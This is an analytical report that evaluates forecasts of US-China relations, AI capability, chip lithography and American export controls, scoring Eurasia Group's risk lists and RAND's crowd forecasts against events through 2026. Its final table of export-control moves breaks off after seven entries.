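China's main leverage was its control of critical minerals, including the rare earths that manufacturers need for magnets, electronics and weapons. According to GZERO Media, Beijing's export restrictions persuaded Trump that the economic and security risk to the United States was real, and both governments then managed their tensions better. Bremmer and Kupchan had foreseen the restrictions, noting that Beijing had used them the previous December and listing them among its likely responses to higher tariffs. But they treated the restrictions as another step towards a breakdown in relations and did not foresee that they would give Washington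 a reason to stop escalating.

Their case for why a compromise was unlikely shows how this happened. They recognised that neither government wanted a crisis, and that Trump feared a stock market crash and wanted a deal he could present as a win. They still wrote that "the structural conditions for compromise are not there", because nothing Beijing was prepared to offer would satisfy him. The possible offers they listed included farm and energy purchases, market access, investment and some help on Ukraine.

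The list left out what China could stop doing. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), China promised to effectively eliminate its export controls on rare earths and other critical minerals, and to end its retaliation against American chipmakers. Beijing could offer these concessions only because it had first taken the measures. A list made in January of what a government can offer will miss any bargaining chips it creates in April.

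The firm had enough information to notice this. In 2023 it had argued that mineral controls would damage China's own economy, which was a reason to expect few of them. In 2024 it ranked "the fight for critical minerals" seventh on its list of risks. That December, GZERO Media wrote that the risk would deserve a place on the list even more over the next two to three years. The 2025 list had no separate heading for minerals, although that was the year they mattered most. None of this work included an estimate of how long American industry could cope without Chinese supplies, or a forecast of what Trump would do when it couldn't.

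The forecast's wording makes it hard to believe that it was a reasonable bet that lost, although that is also possible. Bremmer and Kupchan wrote that Trump's actions "will overwhelm" the relationship's weak stabilisers, and that his personal dealings with Xi would affect the timing of the breakdown but not its direction. Those dealings instead became central to the relationship's recovery.

Eurasia Group's *The Top Risks of 2023* (2023) described its method as "the art of what's not possible", meaning that a good picture of the present rules out many futures. Like Stratfor's similar reasoning from constraints, this method can rule out futures that then happen, as the 2025 report effectively did with the compromise.

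The forecast could still have helped some clients. A manufacturer that stockpiled Chinese magnets in January 2025 would have benefited by summer, but one that permanently dropped its Chinese suppliers would have spent money preparing for a separation that did not happen.

### Promises about minerals are not deliveries

Forecasts about the truce need careful scoring because an official announcement may not settle the outcome. Suppose a forecaster had given a 70% chance that China would lift its rare-earth controls by the end of 2025. The White House announcement of November 2025 seems to resolve the question as "yes". But after the May 2026 summit, Financial News (2026) reported that the two sides had no specific agreement on rare earths. The White House said only that China would address American concerns about shortages, naming yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium. *Five key takeaways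 from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026) reported that American officials were still complaining in September that deliveries fell short.

Although a government's own statement is the best evidence of what it says it has agreed to, it is weak evidence that the other side will comply. A forecaster should therefore ask separately whether the two presidents will announce a deal and whether, for example, American yttrium imports will return to their 2024 level by a given month. Eurasia Group's critics can fairly say that the breakdown did not last, but the dispute that caused it was still unresolved a year later.

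### The AI forecast was easier to judge than the reviewer thought

Eurasia Group (2025) ranked "AI unbound" eighth among its risks for 2025, predicting another year of relentless AI development without adequate safeguards. It expected meaningful limits to emerge only when developers ran short of data, computing power, energy or money. GZERO Media called this the hardest risk in the report to evaluate because so much AI development happens out of view.

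But the forecast was largely about governments, whose laws and treaties are public, so anyone can check whether the main powers passed binding rules on advanced AI in 2025 or agreed on international ones. The United States moved away from such rules. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI safety.

GZERO Media said the forecast may have been "a bit early" because China had forced the Trump administration to allow chip exports and the Communist Party had managed the risk that AI would disrupt its politics. The second reason is relevant to whether AI was causing harm. The first seems to support the forecast, since a government that relaxes its chip controls under pressure is doing less to constrain the technology. "AI unbound" deserves more credit for its main claim than the firm's own reviewer gave it.

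The forecast that AI would develop faster than regulation deserves little credit for skill, though. The same had been true in 2023 and 2024, so assuming no change would have produced the same forecast. A harder test would have been to estimate the probability that a specific law, such as a federal licensing requirement for large models, would pass.

### DeepSeek as a test

On 20 January 2025, two weeks after Eurasia Group published its list, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed about as well as the best reasoning model OpenAI then sold. A week later, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day because investors had begun to doubt that a competitive model needed so many expensive chips. These events were among the year's most important for anyone selling analysis of US-China technology competition.

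Eurasia Group had come fairly close to the general idea a year earlier. According to Global Relay's *Biggest geopolitical risks for 2024 identified*, it warned under "Ungoverned AI" that new geopolitical actors would gain breakthrough capabilities. It also predicted that powerful models would spread beyond governments' control, which fits DeepSeek's decision to let anyone download R1. But the warning named no country, level of performance or date, so a strong model from France or the United Arab Emirates would have fitted it just as well.

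In its January 2025 summary of "AI unbound", the firm did not mention Chinese laboratories. Its entry on the US-China breakdown predicted more chip restrictions but gave no date by which Chinese models might catch up. In late December 2024, DeepSeek had already given a clue to their progress by releasing V3, the model on which it built R1, and reporting that it had trained V3 on a slowed-down Nvidia chip designed to comply with American export rules.

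Eurasia Group's clearest forecast about China's technological lag was its January 2023 statement that China was "a minimum of three to five years" from making the chips it needed, which meant January 2026 at the earliest. In November 2026 Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind", as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If he is right, the forecast has held up so far, but he has an interest in saying so because his government's export policy is easier to defend if it is working.

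That forecast of a five-year lag in Chinese chips did not mean that Chinese models were equally far behind, though a client could easily have read it that way. DeepSeek showed that a laboratory can make up for weaker hardware with better methods and with chips it bought before the rules tightened, so the gap in chips and the gap in models need separate forecasts.

DeepSeek also shows that "no change" in the no-change rule can mean either the same gap or the same rate of change. Suppose, with invented figures, that the best Chinese model was 12 months behind the best American one in January 2024 and eight months behind in January 2025. The forecast for January 2026 would be eight months under the first version and four under the second. The first version works well enough for most political questions, because they have no steady trend. But AI models improve every few months, so a fair test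 of a firm should include both.

Eurasia Group's 2026 forecast on US-China AI competition is hard to score. In "Overpowered", its second risk, the firm wrote that the United States "may build the best models", but that China "may win the market" if it can power and deploy AI at scale. The distinction could be important, because a country can lead in research and still lose customers to a cheaper rival. But with two uses of "may" and an "if", no outcome could prove the forecast wrong. In November, Bessent still described American laboratories as holding a lead that they needed to keep, which fits the first half. The second half could be tested only if the firm named a market and a measure, such as the share of new data centres in Southeast Asia that mainly run Chinese models by the end of 2027.

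### The 2026 red herring and three summits

Eurasia Group corrected its mistake in January 2026. *The Top Risks of 2026* (2026) said that conflict between the two biggest powers "isn't even a top risk". The firm had learned that Trump's economic leverage would be more limited from then on, "and he knows it", and gave this as the reason tariffs would not keep escalating.

Trump and Xi met three times in the next eleven months. In Beijing in May, they agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", as the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) put it. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said this would guide relations for the next three years and beyond. The two leaders also set up a board to discuss trade in less sensitive goods and another for investment.

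AI became a main subject during the September visit to Washington. The American record of the visit is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed to create a channel to communicate about AI incidents and to use the term "super intelligence". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that a separate Super Intelligence Dialogue on risks and benefits was due to hold its next exchange by November.

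The Chinese account was less specific. In Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that the two leaders would make good use of AI dialogue mechanisms and jointly prevent misuse, but he did not mention a deadline or the new name for the technology. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) attributes the incident channel to both governments, so the agreement to create one seems solid, though it is unclear whether officials would use it during a real incident.

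The third meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, produced a more ambitious but less well documented understanding. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. He described the commitment in two ways, saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first version would cover a drone choosing a target, but the second might not. Until both governments publish the same text, a forecaster can't write a fair question about whether either has kept the promise.

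Xi and Joe Biden had set a precedent in November 2024 by agreeing that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. A forecaster who knew this would have given a further statement on military AI a reasonable chance in 2026, once the two countries' presidents had planned several meetings.

The technology dispute continued through the Shenzhen meeting. Three days beforehand, the Commerce Department moved to tighten China's access to advanced chips, including chips Chinese companies rent abroad. The H200 was still the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy with a licence, and Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of them. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) also describes friction over the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, who was caught up in a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy.

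In September, the US and China agreed to extend their trade truce by only two months, to 10 January 2027. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) think the new chip curbs and the unfinished tariff deal will test the détente.

The red herring forecast has been right so far, but its value depends on what "conflict" means. If it means war, almost anyone would have made the same forecast, because the chance in any one year is very low. If it means another breakdown like that of spring 2025, the forecast was useful, since many people feared one. RANE's forecast was clearer because it separated the trade deal, which it expected to last, from technology exports, where it expected trouble. Companies that sell soybeans or rent out AI chips could therefore have found the part that applied to their business.

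Neither firm told clients in its headline that AI itself would become a subject of cooperation. Eurasia Group wrote in "AI eats its users" that the near-term threat was "not superhuman machines" but a decline in human thinking and social life. It may be right about the threat, but it pointed clients away from a subject that governments would discuss in 2026 and on which Washington and Beijing created a new channel. The no-change rule would not have predicted that channel either.

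### The choice of question decides the winner

Comparing Eurasia Group with the no-change rule requires turning the firm's prose into yes-or-no questions and probabilities. Suppose the firm gave an 80% chance to whatever it predicted each year, and the no-change rule always gives change a 20% chance. One possible question is whether relations will be in open breakdown at the end of the year, with trade measures escalating and the leaders no longer negotiating. Another is whether the average American tariff on Chinese goods will rise by at least ten percentage points during the year. The firm's predictions imply "no" to both questions in every year except 2025, when they imply "yes" to both.

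| Question, asked in January of each year from 2023 to 2026 | "Yes" outcomes | Eurasia Group's Brier score | No-change rule's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will relations be in open breakdown at the end of the year? | None | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Will the average tariff rise by at least ten points? | 2025 | 0.04 | 0.19 |

These results assume that December 2026 brings no breakdown or large tariff increase. The results on the two questions are exact opposites because the forecasters differ only in 2025, when each does better on one question. Someone could therefore praise or criticize the firm by choosing the tariff question or the breakdown question, respectively. GZERO Media's harsh verdict is effectively based on the breakdown question, which is fair because the firm used the word "breakdown" in its heading.

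A client learns most from a firm in the years when its forecast differs from the free no-change rule. At one clear departure every four years, collecting ten would take 40 years. The firm could collect them faster by attaching a probability and a deadline to each of the smaller claims already in its essays. The 2025 entry alone predicted that Washington would extend export controls to new sectors such as biotechnology and blacklist more Chinese firms, and that Beijing would suspend some military and diplomatic channels. In that form, a single January report could have supplied more departures from the no-change rule than the firm's headlines did in four years.

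## Crowd and expert-panel forecasts of the technology rivalry

In 2020 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, began breaking large questions about the United States, China and AI into small ones with dates and numbers, and asking a crowd to forecast the answers. Eurasia Group could have done the same with its essays. CSET's programme, first called Foretell, changed hands twice and has since closed. Its forecasts are public, so clients can check them against events. Some, on chips and Chinese AI, were badly wrong.

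### Foretell, INFER and the RAND Forecasting Initiative

Foretell was a pilot with about 1,000 registered forecasters, mostly graduate students. Its successor, INFER, started in 2022 at the University of Maryland with seed money from Open Philanthropy. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative (2024), INFER's founders hoped to extend it to classified government sites. RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, took over the programme in February 2024 and relaunched it that September as the RAND Forecasting Initiative. *RAND's 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (2024) counts 124 questions and 32,565 forecasts that year, and reports that 50 "pro forecasters", chosen for their past accuracy, consistently beat the wider crowd.

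In a May 2025 brochure, RAND (2025) still said it aimed to make the initiative the world's leading crowd forecasting enterprise on policy questions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence*, a proposal for the incoming US administration, had named the initiative as a possible host for a new forecasting programme for the intelligence agencies. The platform was still collecting forecasts in December 2025 but had closed by December 2026. The closing notice gives neither a date nor a reason.

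The RAND Forecasting Initiative reports that 3,433 people made 200,901 forecasts over seven seasons, and that the programme scored 298 of its 409 questions. For each scored question, the archive shows how the crowd's probability changed, its final value, and what happened. The leaderboards rank forecasters against each other, so they don't show the crowd's overall accuracy.

### Breaking up a large question

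In *Future Indices*, Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020) explain how Foretell made large questions scorable. They started with three scenarios for 2025. In "Tense Economic-Security Balance", the AI industry booms while US-China relations worsen. In "Virtually Integrated", the industry booms and relations improve. In "Domestic & Securitized", relations worsen, the economy weakens and AI companies come to depend on military funding. After consulting experts, they left out a fourth combination, in which relations improve but the industry declines, because it seemed unlikely.

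They then listed "predictors", the trends that would lead to each scenario, and chose statistics to stand for each predictor. For tensions between the two countries, they used trade, American O visas (for people of extraordinary ability) issued to Chinese nationals, American opinion of China, and Chinese flights into Japanese airspace. The crowd forecast each statistic, and a formula compared its answer with a projection from past data:

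trend departure = (crowd forecast − projection) / width of the projection's 95% confidence interval

The crowd expected trade of $505 billion in 2021, $142 billion below the projection. The confidence interval was $156 billion wide, so the departure was −142/156, or about −0.9. Dividing by the interval gives more weight to a surprise in a steady series than to one of the same size in an erratic series. When departures that pointed to more tension are counted as positive, the four statistics scored 0.9, 1.1, 0.5 and 0, an average of about 0.6.

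Page and colleagues concluded that the two scenarios with rising tensions were the most likely, and leaned slightly towards the one in which AI booms. They declined to combine the predictors into one score for each scenario, because a second round of averaging would magnify errors in the choice of predictors. The table shows the scores that equal weighting would have given. A positive score means that the crowd's forecast pointed towards the scenario.

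| Predictor | Domestic & Securitized | Virtually Integrated | Tense Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-China tensions | +0.6 | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| Military investment in AI | +0.2 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| Commercial investment in AI | −0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Migration of skilled workers | +0.3 | −0.3 | Not used |
| Remote work in technology | −5.2 | +5.2 | Not used |
| **Average** | **−0.9** | **+0.9** | **+0.3** |
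| **Average without remote work** | **+0.2** | **−0.2** | **+0.3** |

The crowd's forecast for remote work was so far above the trend that it would have ranked "Virtually Integrated" first, even though every sign about the two governments pointed against it. A client who receives an index like this should therefore ask for the individual forecasts behind it.

The statistics can also change for reasons other than the rivalry. In 2020 the pandemic was cutting trade and travel everywhere, so falling trade and fewer visas were ambiguous signs of political tension. But the broad conclusion has held up fairly well. By 2025 the AI industry was booming and the two governments had been through their sharpest trade confrontation, though a truce followed. "Tense Economic-Security Balance" is the closest of the three scenarios to this outcome, but Page and colleagues gave it no probability, so their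 forecast can't be scored.

In Foretell's second attempt, the people who would use the forecasts chose the components. For *Wisdom of the Crowd as Arbiter of Expert Disagreement* (Page, 2021), CSET interviewed 17 people from the military, industry and academia about future relations between the US Department of Defense and Silicon Valley. Ten expected relations to improve over five years and seven did not. The 17 interviewees and 382 members of the crowd forecast 19 statistics and events.

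The optimists' forecasts differed significantly from the others' on three of the 19: public confidence in the military, the revenue of big technology companies, and the value of those companies' military contracts. On all three, the crowd agreed with the people who did not expect relations to improve. With 19 comparisons, about one would look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. The study did not test who was right, but it was useful for showing where the groups disagreed. Two executives who disagree about "US-China technology ties" could use the same procedure to find out whether they disagree about what will happen or about what it would mean.

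### The first 16 trends

CSET scored the crowd against the projection on the first 16 of these statistics to resolve. The projection came from an algorithm that extends past data without using the news. Errors are in units of the confidence interval's width, as in the formula above.

Trade in 2020 shows how the scoring worked. The trend projection was $635 billion, the crowd forecast $510 billion, and the actual figure was $560 billion. The crowd's error was 0.3 and the projection's was 0.5. The crowd correctly predicted that trade would fall below the trend but overestimated the shortfall.

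Across all 16 questions, the crowd's average error was 0.28 and the projection's was 0.54. The crowd was more accurate on nine questions, less accurate on two and tied on five. If the two methods were equally good, there would still be about a 7% chance of one of them winning at least nine of the 11 untied questions, so the result is suggestive but far from conclusive.

About 70% of the crowd's advantage comes from three questions, on the share of software engineering jobs open to remote work, visas for Chinese nationals, and news articles about privacy and security. The remote work question alone accounts for about a third of the advantage. During the pandemic, almost anyone who followed the news could have forecast it better than an algorithm, so a single informed analyst with the same data would have been a better benchmark for the crowd.

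CSET cited the small sample as one reason for caution. It also noted that some questions stayed open during the period they covered, so forecasters could see part of the answer. Where that risk seemed high, CSET checked the crowd's earlier forecasts and found no material difference.

Only three of the 16 directly concerned China: trade, visas and American opinion. The crowd beat the projection on all three. It did worse on facial recognition because it expected funding and negative press coverage to follow their trends, but both fell well below.

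### China's lithography machines

The RAND version of the programme addressed a question that matters more to chip policy, about lithography machines. These machines use light to print circuits onto silicon wafers. The most advanced ones use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML has developed them commercially. Older immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines can still make fairly advanced chips. If China can build lithography machines of these kinds itself, American and Dutch export controls become much less effective.

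In autumn 2024 the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked whether, before 1 January 2026, a Chinese organisation would produce immersion DUV machines that can process at least 140 wafers an hour. It also asked whether, before 1 January 2030, one would produce or sell EUV machines that can process at least 90 wafers an hour. Forecasting closed on 30 November 2024, and the platform did not score either question because RAND's researchers were interested in a longer horizon. In early November, the crowd gave the DUV machine a 25% chance and the EUV machine 32%, according to the initiative's *Forecasted Questions*.

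RAND then compared the crowd with a panel of experts in *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap*. The panel used the Delphi method, in which experts typically give estimates separately, see the group's answers and reasons, and revise their own. ThinkTankWeekly (2026), a site that summarises research reports, calls the panel an expert workshop and reports that the two groups identified similar influences on China's progress, with the panel slightly more accurate. The panel stressed how little time China had.

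That small advantage is weak evidence for expert panels. When the study appeared in May 2026, only the DUV deadline had passed, so at most one of the two questions had an outcome. Suppose the panel had forecast 15% (an invented figure), against the crowd's 25%. If no such machine appeared, their squared errors would be 0.02 and 0.06. With the spread of scores assumed in the earlier comparison of two forecasters, it would take about 200 questions to show that a gap of 0.04 was more than luck.

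The crowd's 32% for EUV by 2030 looks too high compared with ASML's history. The AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* estimated when China would reach large-scale commercial production by adding the time the industry needed to China's starting date. Commercial development of EUV began in 1997 and led to commercial chips in 2020, a gap of 23 years. The same gap gives 2038 if China's effort began in 2015 and 2044 if it began in 2021. A second method matched China's current prototype to ASML's early machines and gave 2037 to 2039. For DUV, the two methods gave dates between 2032 and 2038.

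These dates are for machines that make chips commercially at scale, which is a harder test than RAND's. With DUV, ASML produced the relevant machine three years before a chipmaker used the technology commercially for such chips. Subtracting the same gap from the earliest EUV estimate gives 2034, still well after RAND's deadline.

ASML's history is only one case, so it provides a weak base rate. China knows which of ASML's approaches failed, has hired former ASML engineers, and has a state fund that plans to invest $48 billion, including in lithography. But China's parts suppliers have less experience than ASML's did, and its chipmakers have been reluctant to risk production on domestic machines. The AI Futures Project treats its dates as starting points to adjust, and holds that a forecast date in the 2020s needs strong justification.

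Forecasts can differ because of wording as much as judgement. In March 2026 the semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel predicted "pre-commercial" Chinese EUV tools by 2030. That prediction and the late-2030s forecast could both come true, although Patel's sounds far more optimistic, because ASML had machines that could be called pre-commercial from 2006 to 2019. For a company that depends on export controls staying effective, the date when Chinese factories will make chips in volume matters more than the date when a prototype will work.

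### Resolved questions on chips, AI and China

The table collects resolved questions from the RAND archive, Metaculus and Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. "Final" means the crowd's last probability before forecasting closed. For questions with several ranges as answers, the table shows the correct range. The questions were not chosen at random, so their average would be a poor measure of the crowd's overall accuracy.

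| Question | Crowd's probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Will five leading Chinese chipmakers all escape new US controls in 2021? | 64% in April 2021 | Yes |
| Will China import over $380 billion of chips in 2021? | 8%, final | Yes |
| Will China import $40–50 billion of chipmaking equipment in 2021? | 13%, final | Yes |
| Will US chip exports to China exceed $5.7 billion in the first half of 2021? | 11%, final | Yes |
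| Will the top five equipment makers get 25–30% of their 2021 revenue from China? | 44% in April 2021 | Yes |
| Will US chip exports to China be $8.5–10 billion in 2022? | 71%, final | Yes |
| Will China's main lithography company list a new machine in 2022? | 3%, final | No |
| Will Japan join the US chip controls by 31 March 2023? | 51%, final | Yes |
| Will the Netherlands? | 12%, final | Yes |
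| Will South Korea? | 12%, final | No |
| Will a Chinese model reach the top three on Chatbot Arena within a year? | 24% in November 2024; 30%, final | Yes, in January 2025 |
| Will a Chinese model outrank all of OpenAI's at the end of March 2025? | 26% on 12 March 2025 | No |
| Will Washington bring in new, broad AI export controls between May and December 2025? | 55% in May 2025; 5%, final | No |
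| Will Google's model rank first on 14 November 2025? | 93%, final | Yes |

The crowd's worst cluster of misses was on trade in 2021. The crowd thought Chinese chip imports would most likely be $300–340 billion, but they exceeded $380 billion, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Its Brier score across the five ranges was 0.58 on the scale from 0 to 1, worse than the 0.40 it would have scored by giving each range a 20% chance. On equipment imports, the crowd scored 0.52, again worse than equal guessing. It also underestimated American chip exports to China.

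On all three of these closely related questions, the crowd erred in the same direction as it had on total trade in 2020. The forecasters probably overestimated how quickly hostility between governments reduces trade between companies. Export controls can temporarily raise purchases, because buyers stock up before the rules tighten. On the following year's question about American chip exports, the crowd gave the correct range a 71% probability, but one good answer doesn't show that it had learned from the earlier misses.

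The crowd did better on a question about policy. In April 2021 it gave a 64% chance that none of five large Chinese chipmakers would face new American controls that year, and none did. The forecast came nine months before the deadline, which was early enough for a supplier to use it. Assuming no change would have led to the same prediction.

Allied governments were harder to forecast. In early 2023, 118 people forecast whether Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea or any other country would announce that it was joining the American controls. The final probabilities in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's archive give a Brier score of 0.26 over the four answers, slightly worse than assigning 50% to each. Most of the error came from giving a 12% chance to the Netherlands, which did make an announcement. Part of the error may have come from the resolution criteria, which counted a country that adopted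 only some of the American measures, so a forecaster could have been right that the Dutch would never adopt the whole package and still scored badly.

The most informative miss involved DeepSeek's R1. In October 2024 the initiative asked whether a Chinese language model would rank in the top three within a year on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models' answers without knowing which model wrote each one. In late November the crowd said 24%, and one participant said 4%. R1 ranked third on 23 January 2025, when the crowd's forecast was still only 30%.

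The 24% forecast of a Chinese model near the top had a poor squared error of 0.58, but it was a useful warning that Eurasia Group's list that January did not include. An investor with a large holding in American chip companies could have decided that the risk was worth insuring against.

The archive's final figures can make the crowd look more accurate than it was when a client needed the forecast. On 9 May 2025 the crowd put the chance of new, broad American controls on AI chips, cloud computing or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) at about 55%. That fell to 10% by December and 5% at the end. The question resolved "no", so the squared error was 0.30 for the May forecast and less than 0.01 for the final one. The May figure is the relevant one for a company planning the second half of the year. The question also excluded rules aimed at a single country, so a "no" did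 not mean that a data centre in a particular country would escape new controls.

### Forecasters underestimated AI progress

Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. On AI, both groups expected much slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. The institute's 2025 follow-up lists the probabilities both groups had assigned to results that AI systems later achieved.

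| Achievement by summer 2025 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

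The same improvements in language models drove all four events, so it is fairer to count them as one large surprise about the speed of progress than as four separate ones. The superforecasters' probabilities would imply odds of about one in 32,000 that all four would happen only if the events were independent. Superforecasters' habit of starting from past rates probably made their forecasts worse here, because the rate of progress was rising.

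Projecting a recent trend forward can also underestimate the pace of progress, as it did for language models reaching parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench. ThinkTankWeekly's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a March 2026 RAND review found that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power all pointed to earlier dates for human-level general AI than before. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be, because the forecasters behind all three watch the same releases.

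Forecasters have not underestimated everything, however. The crowd gave some chance to Chinese lithography machines that are probably many years away, and Metaculus forecasters gave a 26% chance to a Chinese lead over OpenAI that did not happen. Software has tended to improve faster than forecasters expected, but factories and machine tools have not. A forecast of "Chinese AI progress" that doesn't separate software from manufacturing is likely to be wrong about at least one of them.

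### How an error about AI becomes an error about politics

Export-control policy rests on forecasts of this kind, as Lennart Heim, a former RAND researcher and one of the initiative's pro forecasters, explains in RAND's *Forecasting Like a Pro*. A mistake about capability can therefore spoil a political forecast even if the political reasoning is perfect. Suppose a new American chip rule depends on whether Chinese laboratories catch up with American ones:

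probability of the rule = P(they catch up) × P(rule if they do) + P(they don't) × P(rule if they don't)

In a hypothetical case, Washington has a 70% chance of imposing the rule if they catch up and a 20% chance if they don't. A forecaster who thinks there is a 10% chance of their catching up would put the chance of the rule at 25% (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.2). If the true chance of catching up is 60%, the forecast should be 50%.

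That error would reverse the decision for the company in Johor, which needs at least a 70% chance of getting its chips on time to break even. If the rule is the only thing that could stop the chips, that chance is 75% under the first forecast, so the company would build. Under the second forecast it is 50%, so the company should not build.

If forecasters all underestimate AI in the same way, averaging more of them would not remove the error. Asking more questions would not remove it either, because forecasts on every question that depends on Chinese capability would be wrong in the same direction. This shared error may be one reason a crowd that does well on elections and wars could do badly on chip policy, though the archive has too few comparable questions to test this.

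The direction of the political response is also uncertain. A Chinese breakthrough might convince Washington that its controls have failed and are only costing American companies sales. If the chance of a new rule after a breakthrough were 10% instead of 70%, raising the probability of catching up from 10% to 60% would lower the chance of the rule from 19% to 14%. Forecasters who agreed about the technology could therefore still disagree about how likely the rule is.

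A client can handle this by separately buying one forecast of capability, with a named benchmark and date, and two conditional forecasts of policy. When DeepSeek released R1, a company with those three numbers could have replaced the first and recalculated the same afternoon. A company with only a single figure for the rule would have had to ask its consultant what assumptions about Chinese AI went into it.

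## Export controls: which parts could be forecast

The US government made nine main changes to its controls on AI chips between October 2022 and November 2026. Six tightened the controls and three loosened them. Outsiders usually had good evidence beforehand of whether a change would tighten or loosen the controls, and often of part of its content. Their evidence about timing got worse after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, because more of the decisions depended on the president. The November 2026 rule that affected Malaysia closed a loophole that had been publicly known for years, but its release followed a scandal few could have foreseen.

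### How a chip control comes about

BIS writes chip controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Commerce Department cited that law when it issued the November 2026 rule without prior notice or public comment, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. An agency ordinarily publishes a proposal, collects comments and then issues the final text. With an interim final rule, it issues the text first and collects comments afterwards. BIS is accepting comments on the November rule until 19 January 2027, two months after it took effect.

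Forecasters therefore lose their clearest warning, a published draft, and official notice can be as short as a day. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026), which gave chip designers more time to apply for approval, has a docket number dated 6 April and took effect on 7 April. The November rule took effect three days after its docket number's date.

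Before that, officials work in private, and outsiders depend on leaks. Even a contact at BIS may know little. In its announcement, BIS described the November rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's security staff. The statement came two days after the treasury secretary publicly criticised the Commerce Department, so BIS may also have been assigning responsibility.

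That criticism concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers and that American officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick* (Lotz, 2026) reports Scott Bessent as saying that the Treasury, the War Department, the State Department and the US trade representative had wanted for months to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, BIS's trade blacklist. But Commerce, led by Howard Lutnick, "has the pen". The Prince method, which adds up the weight of each side, would have given a listing an 80% chance if all five agencies counted equally. It fails here because Commerce drafts the listing and can hold it up by waiting.

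Officials' accounts of the president's policy can also be unreliable. Bessent said Trump had made it very clear that China should get no Nvidia chips above the H100 (Catalini and Rugaber, 2026, *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China*). But in January 2026 BIS had already changed its licence policy for the H200, a newer chip with more memory, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. A client who relied on Bessent's account would have misunderstood the rule then in force.

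The president can settle disagreements between departments, and he may weigh the issue against trade talks. Trump suggested that Lutnick might have delayed action on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Outsiders usually learn about such reasoning after the decision.

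Some controls never appear as published rules. In April 2025 the government privately told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with earlier limits. The public found out six days later, when Nvidia disclosed the requirement to investors. In July, Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant the licences. Anyone resolving a forecasting question from the Federal Register would have recorded no change in either month.

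Licensing practice is even harder to observe, because outsiders seldom see applications or decisions. "Case-by-case review" means that BIS may approve a sale, but doesn't indicate how often it will. Licensing practice is now the main uncertainty for the European company in Johor, because it can't use the exclusion for US-headquartered companies and its chips therefore depend on a licence decision.

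Companies may also misread existing rules. On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance that Chinese-owned companies need a licence for advanced chips even if they are located outside China (Greenberg Traurig, *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*). The requirement dated from November 2023 and remained in force after the 2025 decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. A forecaster who scored the guidance as a new control would have been wrong about the law, though some companies may have experienced it as one.

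### Nine moves in four years

The table lists the main moves and whether outsiders could have expected each part. "Yes" under timing means press reports or a fixed deadline pointed to roughly the right date at least a week ahead. The ratings are rough judgements made with hindsight.

| Date | Move | Direction | Content | Timing | Main public signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | Tightened: licences for the best AI chips sold to China | Yes | Partly | Yes | Nvidia's disclosure in August; press |
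| 17 October 2023 | Tightened: limits extended to slower chips | Yes | Partly | Yes | Press |
| 2 December 2024 | Tightened: limits on memory for AI chips; 140 companies blacklisted | Yes | Partly | Yes | Lobbyists; press |
| 13 January 2025 | Tightened: AI Diffusion Rule | Yes | Yes | Yes | Companies that opposed the leaked plan |
| 15 April 2025 | Tightened: licence for the H20 | No | Yes | No | Press, which then reported a retreat |
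| 13 May 2025 | Loosened: no enforcement of the diffusion rule | Yes | Partly | Yes | Press; compliance deadline |
| 14 July 2025 | Loosened: H20 sales to resume | No | Partly | No | Nvidia's lobbying |
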